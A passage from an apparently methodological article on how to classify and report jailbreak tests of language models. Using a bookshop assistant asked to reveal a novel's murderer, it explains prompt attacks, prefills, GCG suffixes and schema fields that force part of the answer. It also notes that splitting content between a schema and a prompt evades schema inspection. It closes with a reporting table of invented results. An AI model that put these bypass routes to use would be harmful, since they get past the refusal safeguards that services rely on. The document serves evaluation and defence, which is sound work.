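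A drawback of this approach is that it produces a short description, while leaderboards and summaries need labels. "Prompt-based" and "forced" are adequate labels there, as long as readers can also look up the four facts about each test.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant about a novel and ends the message with "The murderer is". This test is prompt-based, even though the unfinished sentence resembles a prefill, because the words come before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still generates the first token of its answer and can refuse, so the customer has controlled only $x$, needed only ordinary access and supplied none of the answer. The result gives some evidence about refusal across rewordings.

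In Anthropic's interface, the same text in a final message is a prompt if the message has the user role and a prefill if it has the assistant role, on models that allow prefills. Without turn markers, as in a base model, this distinction disappears. A tester should therefore record the chat template and the role of the final message so that readers can tell which test was run.

A suffix optimised for an affirmative opening, such as one from GCG, is also prompt-based. The tester changes $x$ and fixes none of the answer's tokens, even if the suffix makes the opening almost certain. The result may look much like a prefilled answer, so it helps to report two numbers: how often the suffix produces the targeted opening, which measures how well the search worked, and how often a harmful answer follows that opening. If a suffix produces the opening 90% of the time and harm follows in 60% of those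 answers, it succeeds in this way 54% of the time. A prefill might give a different rate from the 60%, because the suffix is still in the context and can affect every later token. To test recovery from the opening alone, the tester would have to remove the suffix and write the same opening into the answer.

The last hard case is a schema whose fixed fields contain text. A schema can limit a field to a list of permitted values, and that list can have just one entry. Suppose the bookshop's software requires an answer with two fields, one that can contain only "The murderer is" and another that accepts any text. The decoder gives every token of the fixed phrase a probability of 1, and the assistant continues the text in the second field.

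This is forced decoding, although the tester never used a prefill feature. The tester sets the weights $w$, which fix part of $y$. If the fixed field comes first, the effect is the same as a prefill. If it comes after a field the model fills freely, it is an override partway through the answer. Zhang and colleagues' scheme classifies this as a control-plane attack but has no clear place for the same phrase typed into the assistant's turn. If the evaluation records the variable and the number of fixed tokens, readers can see that the two tests are nearly the same.

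Almost every schema fixes some of the output's tokens, such as field names and punctuation. A field called "title" supplies very little of the answer, whereas a fixed value that names the gardener supplies all of it. The tester should count fixed tokens separately from those the model generated, and make sure the judge doesn't attribute the fixed ones to the model.

The case also matters for access, because a service that rejects prefills may still let customers write part of the answer through schemas with fixed text. This depends on which schema features the service supports and how it checks them. Zhang and colleagues report that inspecting the schema helps against attacks that put all the harmful text there, but largely fails when an attacker splits the content between the schema and the prompt. A test that splits content this way controls both $x$ and $w$, so calling it just a prompt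 test or just a grammar test would leave out one of the two things the tester controlled.

### A reporting form

A reporting form needs the four facts and enough detail, including the number of attempts and the judge, for a reader to tell whether two success rates are comparable. It also needs a date. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at a particular moment, and someone may find a better attack later.

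An evaluation should state its scoring rule on a separate line, because the rule can greatly change how well the models appear to have done. For the same results, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju reported an ordinary success rate of 22.6% and a weighted score of 52.7%, which also took account of partial leaks of harmful information.

The form below describes two tests of the bookshop's assistant, with invented results. The testers asked who the murderer is in each of 200 novels that the assistant knows. In one test, they reworded the question in ten ways. In the other, they kept the original question but started the assistant's answer for it in ten ways.

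| Item | Prompt test | Prefill test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Bookshop assistant, version 3, November 2026 | The same |
| Variable controlled | The request | The first tokens of the answer |
| Access needed to find the attack | Ordinary chat | Control of the assistant's turn |
| Access needed to use it | Ordinary chat, open to every customer | Control of the assistant's turn, open only to the developer |
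| Answer text supplied | None | 5 to 8 tokens, 10 to 14 bits, no suspect named |
| Property claimed | Refusing across rewordings | Returning to refusal after an answer has begun |
| Requests and attempts | 200 novels, 10 wordings each, 1 answer per wording | 200 novels, 10 openings each, 1 answer per opening |
| Settings | Temperature 1, usual system prompt, no output filter | The same |
| Judge and scoring rule | A person checks for the murderer's name; hints don't count | The same, applied only to the text the assistant added |
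| One-shot success | 3% (60 of 2,000 answers) | 60% (1,200 of 2,000 answers) |
| Any-of-10 success | 22% (44 of 200 novels) | 92% (184 of 200 novels) |
| Control | The original question, asked 10 times per novel: 0.5% of answers | A model not trained on the novels, same openings: 12.5% of answers |
| Left untested | What happens after a forced opening | How often customers can get the ending |
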